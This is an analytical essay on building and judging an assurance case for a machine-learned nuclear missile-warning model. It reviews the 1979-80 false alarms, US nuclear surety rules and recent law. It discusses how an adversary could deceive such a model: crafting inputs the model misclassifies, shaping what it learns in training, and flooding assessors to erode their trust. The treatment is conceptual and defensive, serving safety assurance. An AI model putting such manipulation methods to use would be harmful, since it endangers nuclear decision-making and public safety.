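# Building and judging an assurance case for a nuclear warning model under deliberate manipulation

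## Nuclear warning, learned components and assurance cases

A nuclear warning system is the set of sensors, computers, communication links and people through which a government learns that missiles may be flying toward it. A military may propose to add a machine-learned component to this system, meaning software whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A warning model is any such component that helps to detect, classify or score possible missile attacks for human assessors. An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a defined use in a defined setting. Deciding whether a warning model is fit for service is harder than it would be for most software, because a hostile state has a strong reason to study the model and deceive it.

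Warning is one part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which comprises the people, sensors, links and procedures through which nuclear forces receive warning and direction. The natural place to look for a standard for new components is the rules on nuclear surety, which covers the policies, procedures and design features that keep nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control.

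### How missile warning works

The American system has the fullest public record. Much of its outline comes from *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators for the Senate Armed Services Committee. Satellites with infrared sensors first detect the heat of a burning rocket motor shortly after launch, and the system compares that signature with those from earlier launches. Ground-based radars then detect the missile itself, within minutes if it came from a submarine and a few minutes later if it came from a silo on another continent. Detection, confirmation, assessment and decision must all fit into the missile's flight time, which is about 30 minutes for an intercontinental missile and can be shorter for a submarine-launched one.

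Satellites and radars rely on different physics, and the military calls checking one against the other "dual phenomenology". This is useful because a cause that misleads one kind of sensor usually won't affect the other. Some events in the atmosphere and on the ground produce infrared signals that resemble a launch, but they give a radar nothing to track. Radars also produce false alarms. In 1960 a warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and generated a report of a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary.

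Accounts differ on which step requires sensors to agree. In *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) write that an alert goes out only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. The Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington, describes agreement as a condition for launching a retaliatory strike. A Nautilus Institute analysis of an instruction by US Strategic Command, which directs American nuclear forces, places it somewhere between the two, as a way to set the threat level of an event that satellites have already detected. This last reading seems to fit the older record best, since in 1980 a satellite detection alone could bring officers into conference. The difference matters for a warning model because a wrong output does less harm if a second sensor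 must agree before anyone acts on it. Anyone writing an assurance case would need to know exactly which actions wait for that agreement.

People assess the warning data. In 1980 four command posts shared this work: the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, and a main and an alternate National Military Command Center. When data looked threatening or ambiguous, officers at the four posts followed a fixed procedure with three levels of conference. At the first level, duty officers held a missile display conference. If the NORAD commander saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The third level, a missile attack conference, would have brought in the President, but nobody had called one as of October 1980.

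At the lowest level, Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine display conferences in 1979, plus 78 to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America. They explained that there were so many because sensors sensitive enough to miss no launch also report many things that are not launches, and that striking the balance was "a continuing problem".

### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass missile raid because a test scenario had entered the live warning display. The most direct account is a report by Secretary of Defense Harold Brown, circulated in the White House under a cover memorandum by Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*. Brown wrote that within about a minute, officers at SAC and the National Military Command Center had noticed evidence that the attack was not real. The satellites and radars were working normally, but the satellites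 showed no launches and the radars showed none of the more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on the display. A threat assessment conference judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm.

In those minutes, ten fighters took off, and so did the President's airborne command post, without him on board. Newspapers blamed a technician for loading the wrong tape, but the National Security Archive calls that account a distortion. Software that simulated an attack to test the computers had moved into the regular display for reasons nobody could explain, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be replicated.

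Three more false displays occurred within two weeks in 1980. Brown described them to President Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). On 28 May, a display at SAC showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds while one at the alternate command center showed 9,000. On 3 June, SAC's display showed 2 missiles and then 200, and in less than two minutes SAC had ordered its bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines. The episode lasted about half an hour. It happened again on 6 June. Investigators traced all three to NORAD's communications equipment. NORAD continuously sent the other posts a test message in the same format as a real attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty integrated circuit replaced some of the zeros with 2s.

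Air Force personnel gave Hart and Goldwater three reasons why they had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sequence that a real launch would produce, and the command posts were seeing different things. The senators concluded that the human part of the system had corrected the mechanical part, and Brown drew much the same lesson. That seems right, but the officers could correct the machine only because they had something to compare it with. Brown noted that indications from the sensors appeared on the same boards as the computer's output, so duty officers suspected a false alarm from the start. A warning model that showed assessors only its own conclusions, without the sensor data, would remove that comparison.

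Other parts of the record are less reassuring. After the 3 June error, NORAD changed its software to catch a repeat, but the change did not immediately identify the error when it recurred on 6 June. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off on 3 June after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. Brown also worried that "the experience of repeated false alarms" might one day lead people to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers could have dealt with a real attack if someone had first introduced stray and erroneous data into the system. They left the question open, and a warning model now raises a similar problem.

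### Where machine learning comes in

Sensitive sensors still produce more alarms than people can comfortably examine. Space Force personnel follow more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event, according to *Inaugural "Fight Tonight" Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023). By those figures, about five events a month are real. The article, from Space Systems Command, which acquires the service's satellites and ground systems, describes a $5.4 million project called False Track Reduction using Machine Learning. Its algorithms use dozens of features of a track, such as motion, speed and altitude, to sort real events from false ones. In a proof-of-concept study on more than 100,000 tracks, the method removed 80 per cent of the false ones without discarding any real events.

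That result is useful but has clear limits. An 80 per cent cut would still leave about 240 false alarms for each real event. Sodders does not say how many of the test tracks were real launches. If the proportion matched daily operations, only about 83 were, and getting all 83 right is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true miss rate of up to about 3.5 per cent. The study may well have used a higher proportion of real launches, which would lower that upper limit.

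In January 2024 C4ISRNET, a defence trade outlet, reported that the contractor, Northrop Grumman, was still refining the software, for delivery in early 2025 and for use with the Space-Based Infrared System, the main American constellation of missile-warning satellites. John Stengel, a Northrop director, told the outlet that the software would flag a track that did not look like a real missile but still show it to the operator, who would decide. Sodders instead describes the aim as reducing the number of false events that operators see. The difference matters for safety, because a wrong label wastes the operator's attention if every track is shown but can hide a real launch if the software withholds tracks. Neither article describes a test in which anyone tried to fool the software.

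Space Systems Command planned operational acceptance of this software by March 2025, but there seems to be no public confirmation that it took place, so it would be a mistake to call the software fielded. The Space Force did accept new data processing for its warning satellites, which Space Operations Command took into service on 23 September 2025. The announcement describes more automation and does not mention machine learning. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, describes the existing systems as semi-automated, with human operators who interpret the data and assess the threat.

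The most recent step is a request to industry. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, was taking proposals for Defense Innovation Unit's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*|

A government office has called for a tool to merge satellite imagery, radar and other sensor feeds, live video and classified intelligence reports into one picture of space and missile threats, with responses due by 24 September. The office wants results on screen within five seconds of the data's arrival, and preferably within two. It also wants alerts with confidence scores that can support an analyst in the loop, a human who only supervises, or a fully automated workflow. The call requires documentation of models, training data and test data for government evaluation, which an assurance case would also need. It refers to degraded data but not to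 deliberate deception.

Nothing in the project description refers to nuclear warning either. Military Times reported the call as a missile-defence project, while Agahi discusses it as a possible aid to nuclear early warning. Missile defence tracks incoming weapons to shoot them down, and a false track may waste a scarce interceptor. Nuclear warning tells a government whether it is under attack, and a false track there feeds into a decision about nuclear forces. Yet the missions share equipment. Combat Forces Command, the Space Force's operational arm, accepted a new long-range radar in Alaska in December 2025 for missile warning, tracking and targeting together, and cited better interceptor precision among its benefits. A tool tested for missile defence could therefore end up informing nuclear assessments without anyone having checked whether it suits that purpose. An assurance case guards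 against this to some extent, because it holds only for the use specified in it.

Saltini and colleagues expect machine learning to spread further into warning and decision support, mainly by fusing data from several sensors to reduce false alarms. They infer this from official statements, since much of the system is classified. Fusion also creates a weakness that they do not dwell on. If one model combines the infrared and radar data into a single score, an attacker who can deceive that model no longer has to defeat two independent checks.

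### Manipulation, noise and faults

Manipulation is deliberate action by an adversary to make the warning model give a wrong or misleading output. The adversary might try to make an attack look harmless, make something harmless look like an attack, or produce so many doubtful alarms that assessors stop trusting the model. It might do this by changing what the sensors can observe, interfering with the software and its data links, or influencing the examples on which developers train the model. Training needs particular care because a foreign military has some influence over what the model learns about it. Stengel told C4ISRNET that developers must add new foreign weapons to the training scenarios as they appear.

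An opponent would choose plausible data, look for inputs on which the model fails, and save them for when a failure would help the opponent most. Noise and faults have no such purpose. For example, the faulty circuit in 1980 inserted 2s whether or not the result was believable, which is why officers recognized the error so quickly.

Suppose that an infrared launch-event classifier, invented here for illustration, scores satellite detections as likely or unlikely launches and misses one real launch in 10,000. At about five real launches a month, chance alone would produce a miss roughly once in 150 years. But if an opponent discovers which launches the classifier misses and can reproduce their appearance, the opponent can choose the day of the miss, and the one-in-10,000 rate is almost no guide to how likely that is. Ordinary testing estimates an average, the probability $\Pr_{x \sim D}[f(x)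 \neq y]$ that the model's output $f(x)$ differs from the truth $y$ when events $x$ come from the usual distribution $D$. Manipulation raises the worst-case question of whether the set $S$ of inputs that the opponent can bring about contains any $x$ with $f(x) \neq y$, and whether the opponent can find it.

Requiring two kinds of sensor to agree makes false warnings less likely, whether they come from chance or an opponent, but makes real attacks more likely to go unconfirmed. Suppose each sensor independently raises a false alarm in one case in 1,000 and misses one real launch in 1,000. If a warning needs both, chance produces a false warning once in a million cases but blocks about two real warnings in 1,000, because a miss by either sensor is enough. Similarly, an opponent must deceive both sensors in a consistent way to fake an attack, which is hard, but only one to hold up confirmation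 of a real attack. In practice, a single detection can still bring people into conference, which reduces the problem unless the warning model has already filtered out the detection.

### The parts of an assurance case

Test results alone do not tell a decision-maker whether a warning model is acceptable, since someone still has to explain why those tests bear on that use against that opponent. An assurance case sets the explanation out so that others can attack it. Its basic unit is the claim, a statement that is either true or false and that the case must support. A claim usually rests on narrower sub-claims, and these rest in the end on evidence such as test reports, design analyses or operating records. A side-claim gives the reason why the sub-claims or the evidence are enough to support the claim above them. For the invented classifier, a small fragment might read:

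- Claim: the classifier will not cause assessors to overlook a real launch, or to reach it too late, when the adversary in the threat model tries to manipulate it.
- Sub-claims: (a) every detection reaches an assessor, whatever its score; (b) that adversary cannot push the score of a real launch below the level for immediate review.
- Side-claim: (a) and (b) are enough, because the classifier affects assessors only through the order in which they see detections.
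- Evidence: for (a), the software design and its test logs; for (b), the results of adaptive tests, in which the testers know the defence and design their attempts against it.

The threat model in the first line describes the adversary's goals, access, knowledge and resources. Without it, the claim would have no fixed meaning, because no classifier withstands an adversary who can do anything.

The side-claim is the line that authors most easily leave out, and it is the weakest in this fragment. Suppose that both sub-claims are true, but the adversary fills the screen with harmless events that score as high as a real launch. The real launch is listed for immediate review along with several hundred other events, and the assessors reach it too late. The top claim is then false even though each item of evidence is sound. This scenario is a defeater, a specific reason why a claim, an inference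 or an item of evidence might be wrong. The authors could add a third sub-claim about how many high-scoring events the adversary can create, narrow the top claim, or accept that the case fails.

Two notations are commonly used to draw such arguments. Goal Structuring Notation, which came out of the University of York, calls claims "goals" and evidence "solutions", and places "strategies" between them to describe how a goal breaks down into smaller ones. Claims, Arguments, Evidence, which grew largely out of work at the London consultancy Adelard, joins claims to their support through an argument node. Goal Structuring Notation lets an author attach a side-claim to a strategy as an optional "justification", while recent forms of Claims, Arguments, Evidence treat it as a claim that needs its own support. The latter approach seems safer for a warning model. In the fragment above, the side-claim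 contains the assumption that an adversary would exploit, and a reviewer who sees it as a claim is more likely to ask for the evidence.

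## What nuclear surety rules demand

The rules on nuclear surety in the United States come from the Department of Energy, which designs and builds the weapons, and the Department of Defense, which has custody of them for most of their lives. Both put the burden of proof on whoever wants to operate something new, so an item can be kept out without evidence that it is dangerous. Under the *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014), for example, units may use only certified procedures, equipment and software in nuclear weapon system operations, and they may not begin a new operation until officials have approved the safety rules for it.

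### The four standards

The current text of the standards is in the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), an instruction numbered 3150.02 that took effect on 17 December 2024. They call for positive measures, meaning design features, safeguards and procedures whose express purpose is the safety, security or control of nuclear weapons. The measures must:

1. prevent a weapon from producing a nuclear yield in an accident or incident, or after a crew has jettisoned it;
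2. prevent anyone from deliberately pre-arming, arming, launching or releasing a weapon, except to carry out emergency war orders or at the direction of competent authority;
3. prevent those same steps from happening inadvertently, in all normal and credible abnormal environments;
4. prevent unauthorized access or unauthorized actions, "by physical or digital means", that may lead to the loss of a weapon or to its unauthorized arming, launch or release.

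Only the standard on unauthorized access and actions is new. It replaces a simple requirement in the 2014 manual for adequate security of nuclear weapons. In the Department of Defense press release *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, the official Deborah Rosenblum said that the standards had not substantively changed since 1960. The department said it revised them because it increasingly relies on digital technology as it replaces Cold War weapon systems.

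The instruction defines "digital means" to cover methods of logical access (access through a computer or network) to information technology, operational technology and their interfaces, including the hardware and software that generate, process, store or communicate data. Breaking into a data link or altering software would count, but an opponent can change what a satellite can see, whether to deceive a warning model now or to influence its later training, without access to any computer. So even if this standard applied to warning, it would miss the form of manipulation most specific to learned components.

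### Is the new wording in force?

Under the instruction, changes to the standards take effect only after the department has published implementing documents and the military services have revised theirs. The existing documents stay in force until then.

This does not seem to have happened yet. The Pentagon's official list of its manuals, the Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*, includes changes dated as late as 10 July 2026 but still shows the 2014 safety manual, last amended in May 2021. The Air Force has made part of the change. Its policy directive of 8 January 2026, the Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons and Systems Surety* (2026), implements both the 2024 instruction and the 2014 manual, although their fourth standards differ. On the public record, then, the old wording still governed almost nineteen months after the department announced the new one. There may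 be classified changes, though the same list dates the classified manual on nuclear weapon security to May 2022.

The update to the Air Force's detailed software criteria, *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020), is also late. Segura's *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria* describes a three-day session in which more than 80 specialists from the service, other government bodies and industry worked on a new version. In Catanach's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025), the caption to a photograph of that work, taken on 4 June 2025, says the Air Force was expected to publish the update later that year. In July 2026 the service's publications site apparently still carried the 2020 edition with its 2022 amendment. Anyone writing an assurance case now is therefore working to a standard that the Air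 Force intends to replace, and it would be prudent to address both versions.

### Certifying software

The delay does not affect the duty to certify software, because that duty is already in the 2014 manual. To certify an item, a military department must determine that it can safely perform its assigned nuclear functions. Under the Department of Defense's 2024 instruction, the services must certify software before nuclear operations and evaluate it routinely throughout the system's life.

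The Department of Defense's manual sets out how to certify equipment and software that the department develops itself. The program manager submits data to show that the item meets the safety criteria. Independent reviewers analyse the data and make a recommendation. The military department then certifies the item or sends the package back. Any significant modification, meaning one that could degrade surety, requires a new certification before anyone uses the item with an operational weapon system.

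That last requirement would be hard to meet with a learned component. When programmers edit ordinary software, a reviewer can check which lines changed and what depends on them. Retraining adjusts a very large number of parameters and can alter the model's behaviour on inputs the developers didn't mean to affect. If the rule applied to the invented launch-event classifier, each retraining on new foreign missiles would probably count as a significant modification. The developers would have to either certify the model frequently or let it become outdated, and an opponent could exploit a rushed review as well as an outdated model.

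This certification, however, is meant only to ensure that equipment does not expose a weapon to abnormal environments, send it unintended signals or help someone send it unauthorized ones. A warning model sends no signals to a weapon, so it could meet these aims and still be easy to deceive.

### What "prevent" means

Each of the four surety standards begins with the word "prevent", but they don't require proof that a disaster cannot happen. The glossary to the Department of Defense's instruction defines preventing an event as minimizing the possibility that it will occur, and adds that the word "does not imply absolute assurance". The 2014 manual similarly describes positive measures as giving acceptable, not absolute, assurance against an accident or unauthorized act.

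The Department of Energy interprets "prevent" more literally but reaches much the same conclusion. Under its *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), an order of 5 August 2026, the word implies an absolute assurance that nobody can guarantee, but prevention must remain a primary goal.

Other provisions also imply that the rules do not demand proof. The Department of Defense's manual lets a safety study group draft rules for continuing to operate a weapon system with an identified vulnerability. The 2024 instruction calls for commanders' perspective on the operational risks the military is accepting, and its definition of safety allows for the constraints of operational effectiveness, time and cost.

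Rejecting a warning model only because its makers cannot prove it immune to deception therefore holds it to a stricter standard than the surety rules set for the weapons themselves. The disclaimer concerns the outcome, which nobody can promise, but it does not excuse anyone from showing that the measures exist and work.

The Department of Energy's order on nuclear explosive work, such as assembly and dismantlement, is demanding but does not require proof. Each credible scenario that leads to an unintended nuclear detonation or a violent reaction of the main explosive charge must have a positive measure that effectively interrupts it, and a second, independent one in case the first fails. Measures that depend on each other count as one. An operation that lacks the second measure but achieves adequate safety in some other way needs approval from the Under Secretary for Nuclear Security. Under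 the order, removing the hazard altogether is the best kind of measure, followed by engineered features, with passive ones preferred to active ones. Administrative procedures are for cases where engineering is impossible or impractical.

Two independent measures are the minimum. The order also sets a goal of continuous improvement, so that the likelihood of unintended detonation or dispersal of radioactive material is "as low as reasonably practical". The phrase is common in safety regulation. Its best-known version, in British law, obliges operators to keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

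The Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2024), an order that primarily addressed malevolent acts, used almost the same words. Its overarching objective was to reduce the likelihood of specified consequences to "as low as reasonably practicable". Its replacement, the Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026), omits that sentence from the corresponding passage. Little should be read into the omission, since the new order still requires periodic assessment of measures against existing and emerging threats. But anyone who wants to cite the phrase as the American standard for risk from an adversary will now find it in the order on accidents, not the one on malevolent acts.

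### The numerical criteria

The best-known figures in nuclear surety come from three design requirements. The Department of Defense lists them in *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Nuclear Matters Handbook, and the Department of Energy kept the same figures in its August 2026 order.

- In normal environments, before the weapon receives its enabling signals, the probability of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime.
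- In abnormal environments, it must not exceed one in a million per credible accident or exposure.
- If the weapon's high explosive goes off at a single point, the probability of a nuclear yield greater than the equivalent of four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million.

Normal environments are the conditions designers expect in storage, transport and use, such as extremes of temperature, the shock of a missile launch or a container falling up to two inches. Abnormal environments include plane crashes, lightning strikes, shipboard fires and bullets. The Department of Defense's manual describes the hazard more explicitly, limiting premature detonation "due to warhead component malfunctions" when no input signals are present except specified ones, such as those for monitoring. It sets looser limits for later stages, such as one in 10,000 for a warhead after launch and before the final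 arming signal.

Testing alone could not establish figures like one in a billion. If a system has no failures in $n$ independent trials, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about $3/n$. Engineers would therefore need about three million accidents without a detonation to support a limit of one in a million per accident, and about three billion weapon lifetimes without one to support a limit of one in a billion per lifetime.

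Engineers rely instead on the physics of the design and the independence of its parts. According to the handbook, modern weapons enclose the components essential to detonation in a barrier that blocks electrical energy. Switches called stronglinks let a signal through the barrier only if it has a particular pattern, which designers choose to be unlike anything lightning or static electricity produces. Other parts, called weaklinks, fail at lower levels of heat or shock than the stronglinks and leave the weapon inoperable. Weapons typically have two stronglinks with different patterns. If their failures are independent, the probability that both fail is the product of their individual failure probabilities, just as it is for false alarms from two independent sensors.

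The reasoning is sound for fires and lightning but not for an opponent, because an opponent who obtained the pattern that opens a stronglink could supply it. For deliberate acts, the Department of Energy's order instead requires a combination of personnel security, physical security and use control (features that block or delay unauthorized use), and officials must continually reassess these measures against new threats. The order's public text gives no probability for such acts, though a classified attachment has further requirements. Surety practice therefore offers little support for requiring a warning model to meet a one-in-a-billion figure against manipulation.

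Weapons and warning models also fail differently. The handbook separates safety from reliability because safety is about how things fail and reliability is about what must work. A weapon can fail safely by doing nothing, since it then doesn't detonate. A warning model that does nothing may miss an attack, and it can also fail by raising a false alarm. The nearest thing to a safe failure might be for the model to pass on every detection unsorted, but assessors would then have to handle all the false alarms that the model was supposed to filter out.

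Even for chance errors, using the number without its unit would be misleading. With about 6,500 potential missile events a month, a chance error rate of one in a million per event would mean one wrong output about every 13 years. Showing by test that a model misses no more than one real launch in a million would take about three million launches. At five launches a month, collecting them would take 50,000 years.

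### Do the rules reach a warning model?

The Department of Defense's instruction defines a nuclear weapon system as a nuclear weapon and a means of delivering it, with the associated support equipment, facilities, procedures, personnel and specialized transport vehicles. A warning model is neither a weapon nor a means of delivery, so only "support equipment" could cover it, and that reading looks forced. The Air Force's definition narrows the phrase to specialized support equipment, and the 2014 manual uses "support equipment" for things like the gear crews use to handle weapons.

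The Air Force directive also binds the Space Force, which runs the warning satellites. The Department of the Air Force extended surety beyond weapons to reactors, nuclear propulsion and radioactive sources for use in space, but not to missile warning.

Nuclear command and control has a separate rule, Directive S-5210.81, which is classified. The 2024 instruction refers readers to it and describes the safety, security and control of nuclear command and control as "of paramount importance". The instruction defines nuclear command and control as the President's exercise of authority and direction over nuclear operations through established command lines. Warning informs that exercise of authority but isn't obviously part of it. The classified directive may well contain demands on warning systems, but the public documents don't show whether it does.

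A more basic gap concerns authority. If a manipulated warning model helps persuade a President that missiles are on their way, and the President orders a launch, the order comes from competent authority, so the ban on deliberate launch does not apply. The launch is not inadvertent, no accident has occurred, and nobody has gained unauthorized access to a weapon. All four standards are satisfied, so under the instruction's definitions the worst consequence of a false warning would not count as a failure of surety.

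The rules come closer to covering a missed attack. The Department of Energy's orders require protection against "denial of authorized use", which covers attempts to stop a weapon from working when the President has authorized its use. But this requirement concerns the weapon, not what the President knows.

Some other rules apply to the systems around the weapon. The Department of Energy must help the Pentagon designate critical equipment for nuclear command and control and ensure that it meets criteria from national security directives and the surety programs. If officials designated a warning model as critical equipment, some surety criteria would formally apply to it. The list of designated equipment does not seem to be public. Under the 2024 instruction, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation independently reviews and reports on whether nuclear command and control systems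 would survive in contested environments. The Department of War also lists a December 2024 manual on operational testing of AI-enabled systems. A warning model could come under any of these through acquisition and testing rules rather than through the four standards.

The public document closest to a rule about warning is the Strategic Command instruction that uses agreement between sensors to help set an event's threat level. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, the instruction applies to the command and to organizations that validate and report the capabilities of nuclear weapon systems for it. Strategic Command withheld parts of the text, including some unclassified passages that would reveal classified relationships when read together. The public parts cover how people categorize an event and do not set a level of deception that a component must withstand.

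### What Congress has added

Section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025, an annual law that sets US defence policy, addresses AI and nuclear weapons. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* quotes the section's central sentence, which makes it US policy that AI should not "compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", whether through the functioning of weapons, the validation of communications from command authorities, or the principle that carrying out a President's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human actions.

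This section has limited force. The Emerging Technology Observatory's database of AI laws lists it under a title that begins "Sense of Congress". Such provisions state an opinion and normally create no enforceable duty. The policy sentence also sets no test and names nobody to apply one.

Its wording has the same gap as the surety standards. The examples cover weapons and the orders sent to them, but warning information travels in the opposite direction. The Center for AI Policy summarizes the section as keeping nuclear weapons under "meaningful human control", which seems broader than the sentence it quotes. A crew that carries out an order by hand has taken a positive human action even if the order was based on a false alarm.

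*U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, a statement by Encode, an advocacy group that welcomed the section, interprets it as allowing AI in early warning while people keep the decision to use nuclear weapons. That reading of the law is probably right, but permission to use AI leaves open how good the AI has to be.

Section 6504 of the same act deals more directly with manipulation. According to the Center for AI Policy, it creates an AI Security Center, whose work includes guidance on defending against "counter-AI techniques" (ways to attack or deceive AI systems) and on adopting AI securely in national security systems. The guidance is for national security systems in general, so a nuclear warning program would have to decide how much of it to adopt and how strictly.

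The next year's act became law on 18 December 2025 (Federation of American Scientists, *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*). In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) count nearly two dozen provisions on AI in the act. Many aim to speed up adoption, while others require the Pentagon to develop standards and frameworks for its use of AI. Section 1535 sets up a steering committee of senior officials to forecast the development of AI, study threats and write policies to reduce risk, according to Lawfare. These efforts may in time produce a standard that a warning model has to meet, but they cover the Pentagon's AI as a whole.

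### What carries over by analogy

No public surety rule clearly binds a warning model, then, so an assurance case that relies on surety standards rests mostly on an analogy. The analogy still carries some weight because the Department of the Air Force calls surety the centerpiece of its nuclear enterprise, and the people who would accept a warning model work in that culture. They are likely to expect the same habits from the model's developers, even if the surety definitions don't cover the model.

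When a program office voluntarily applies surety standards to a warning model by analogy, no one enforces them. The office can drop the inconvenient ones when the schedule slips and still describe the model as meeting "surety principles". An assurance case can reduce this danger by listing each demand it adopts and naming the official who agreed to it, so that a later omission is visible. Adopting the standards this way seems worth the trouble, because a standard written from scratch for one project would be at least as easy to weaken.

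The procedural demands carry over best, such as the burden on the proposer and new certification after significant changes. The requirement for two independent measures also carries over, and it is stricter than it looks. In the scenario where an opponent pushes the invented classifier's score for a real launch below the level for immediate review, one measure could be software that shows assessors every detection, whatever its score. The assessors' vigilance would not count as the second measure if they worked through the detections in the order the classifier chose, because their attention would then depend on the classifier. A radar report that reached them by a separate route would count, provided it arrived in time to matter. It would stop counting if a later upgrade fused the radar data into the same classifier.

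## Stating the claim: role, adversary and failure

Before a program office can show that a warning model meets demands like these, it has to write down exactly what it is claiming. "The model is robust" is too vague, because no test could prove it wrong. If testers produce a real launch that the model scores as harmless, the developers can reply that the launch was unrealistic, or that "robust" never meant perfect. "Acceptably secure" has the same problem. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (Mohamad, 2023) points out that people interpret the phrase in different ways, so an assurance case also has to define the level of security that the product should reach.

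Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), most of whom work in the Pentagon's digital and AI office, offer a better starting point in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*. Their framework gives every AI system the same top claim, that within its defined scope and throughout its lifecycle it will achieve its intended outcomes without introducing unacceptable risks. Each program then has to define "scope" and "unacceptable". For a warning model that an adversary may try to deceive, this means naming the model version, its role, the operating conditions, the threat model, the failures the claim rules out and the period it covers.

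The version and the period matter because a true claim can become false without anyone noticing. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on robots and other machines that act in the physical world, ties every claim of trustworthiness to one configuration, environment and body of evidence. Even a well-supported claim can lapse when software, calibration or human behaviour changes.

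Engineers usually limit a claim to the operating conditions they have tested, which is honest, but an opponent can wait until those conditions do not hold. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 112 studies, describes a more useful form of claim, in which the system is safe only within a tested envelope and must detect when it has left the envelope and move to a safe state, for example by handing over to a person. Engineers should therefore base a warning model's claim only on conditions that operators can check while the model is running, and write down what happens when a check fails.

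### The running example

The invented launch-event classifier now needs a full description. Every number attached to it is invented too, except where the text names a source.

The classifier sorts each event that the infrared satellites detect into launch or non-launch and gives the assessors a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for events that look more like launches. Events that score 0.68 or more go onto a list for immediate review, and the rest appear below it in order of score. Assessors can see every event and open its sensor data. The classifier receives no radar data, so radar reports reach the assessors separately. The classifier cannot issue an alert. It does not learn while in service. Developers retrain it offline and give each retrained version a new number. If it fails or an officer switches it off, events appear in order of arrival.

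The score is advisory, and the claim depends on it staying advisory. Because every event stays on the screen, an opponent who lowers the score of a real launch must also rely on the assessors not reaching that event in time. The European Leadership Network's *A Guardrails and Self-Assessment (GSA) Framework for Emerging and Disruptive Technologies*, a set of recommendations on new technology in NC3, advises states to define explicit uses for each technology and keep to them throughout its life. The think tank is concerned that geopolitical competition pushes technologies into uses for which nobody has thoroughly tested them. For this classifier, that would most likely happen if someone connected its score to an automatic alert.

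### Three failures

Manipulation can make a warning model do harm in three ways:

- **Induced false alarm:** assessors treat a harmless event as a launch.
- **Suppressed true warning:** assessors miss a real launch or reach it too late.
- **Lost confidence:** assessors discount the system, so that they ignore or play down its warnings even when these are correct.

False alarms and suppressed warnings concern single events, while the assessors' confidence usually erodes over many. An opponent might damage that confidence without causing a wrong output, by convincing the assessors that it could cause one. If they then distrust only the classifier, they go back to working through events in order of arrival, which is slower. The opponent gains much more if they come to distrust infrared warning altogether.

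A single measure cannot cover all three failures. By the Space Force's figures, about five of the 6,500 potential events each month are real, so a classifier that called every event harmless would be 99.9 per cent accurate but suppress every warning.

Reducing one failure can also increase another. Suppose that, without interference, real launches always score at least 0.80 and the most launch-like harmless events reach 0.55. Now suppose that an adversary can shift any score by up to 0.10 in either direction. To keep every real launch on the immediate-review list, the threshold can be no higher than 0.70. To keep every harmless event off it, the threshold must be above 0.65. The classifier's 0.68 satisfies both. But if the adversary can shift scores by 0.15, the threshold would have to be at most 0.65 and also above 0.70, which is impossible. In general, if $L$ is the lowest score of a real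 launch, $B$ the highest score of a harmless event and $\Delta$ the largest shift, a threshold $t$ must satisfy

$$B + \Delta < t \le L - \Delta,$$

and such a $t$ exists only if $L - B > 2\Delta$. Beyond that point the designers have to choose which failure to allow. Real data would probably be less kind than this, because the scores of launches and harmless events are likely to overlap even when nobody interferes.

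Designers who choose to avoid missing real launches will lower the threshold, which adds harmless events to the list and can reduce assessors' confidence in it. If the list held five real launches and 45 harmless events a month, one entry in ten would be real. If a lower threshold or an opponent's efforts raised the number of harmless events to 495, only one entry in 100 would be real, and assessors would learn to expect each entry to be harmless.

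A program could protect assessors' confidence by training them to rely on the score or by presenting it as more certain than it is, but they would then be more likely to accept a wrong score. The European Leadership Network lists both trust gaps and overreliance among the operational risks in NC3, and a remedy for one can easily worsen the other. The claim therefore needs a separate limit for each failure, because a program held only to a combined limit could meet it while neglecting whichever failure was hardest to prevent.

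### Building the threat model

**Goals.** Different adversaries would want different failures. A state preparing a first strike would want to suppress a true warning. It would have less reason to cause a false alarm, which might provoke nuclear retaliation against it, but a third party hoping to draw two rivals into war might want one. A long-term rival might prefer to wear down confidence in the model over years.

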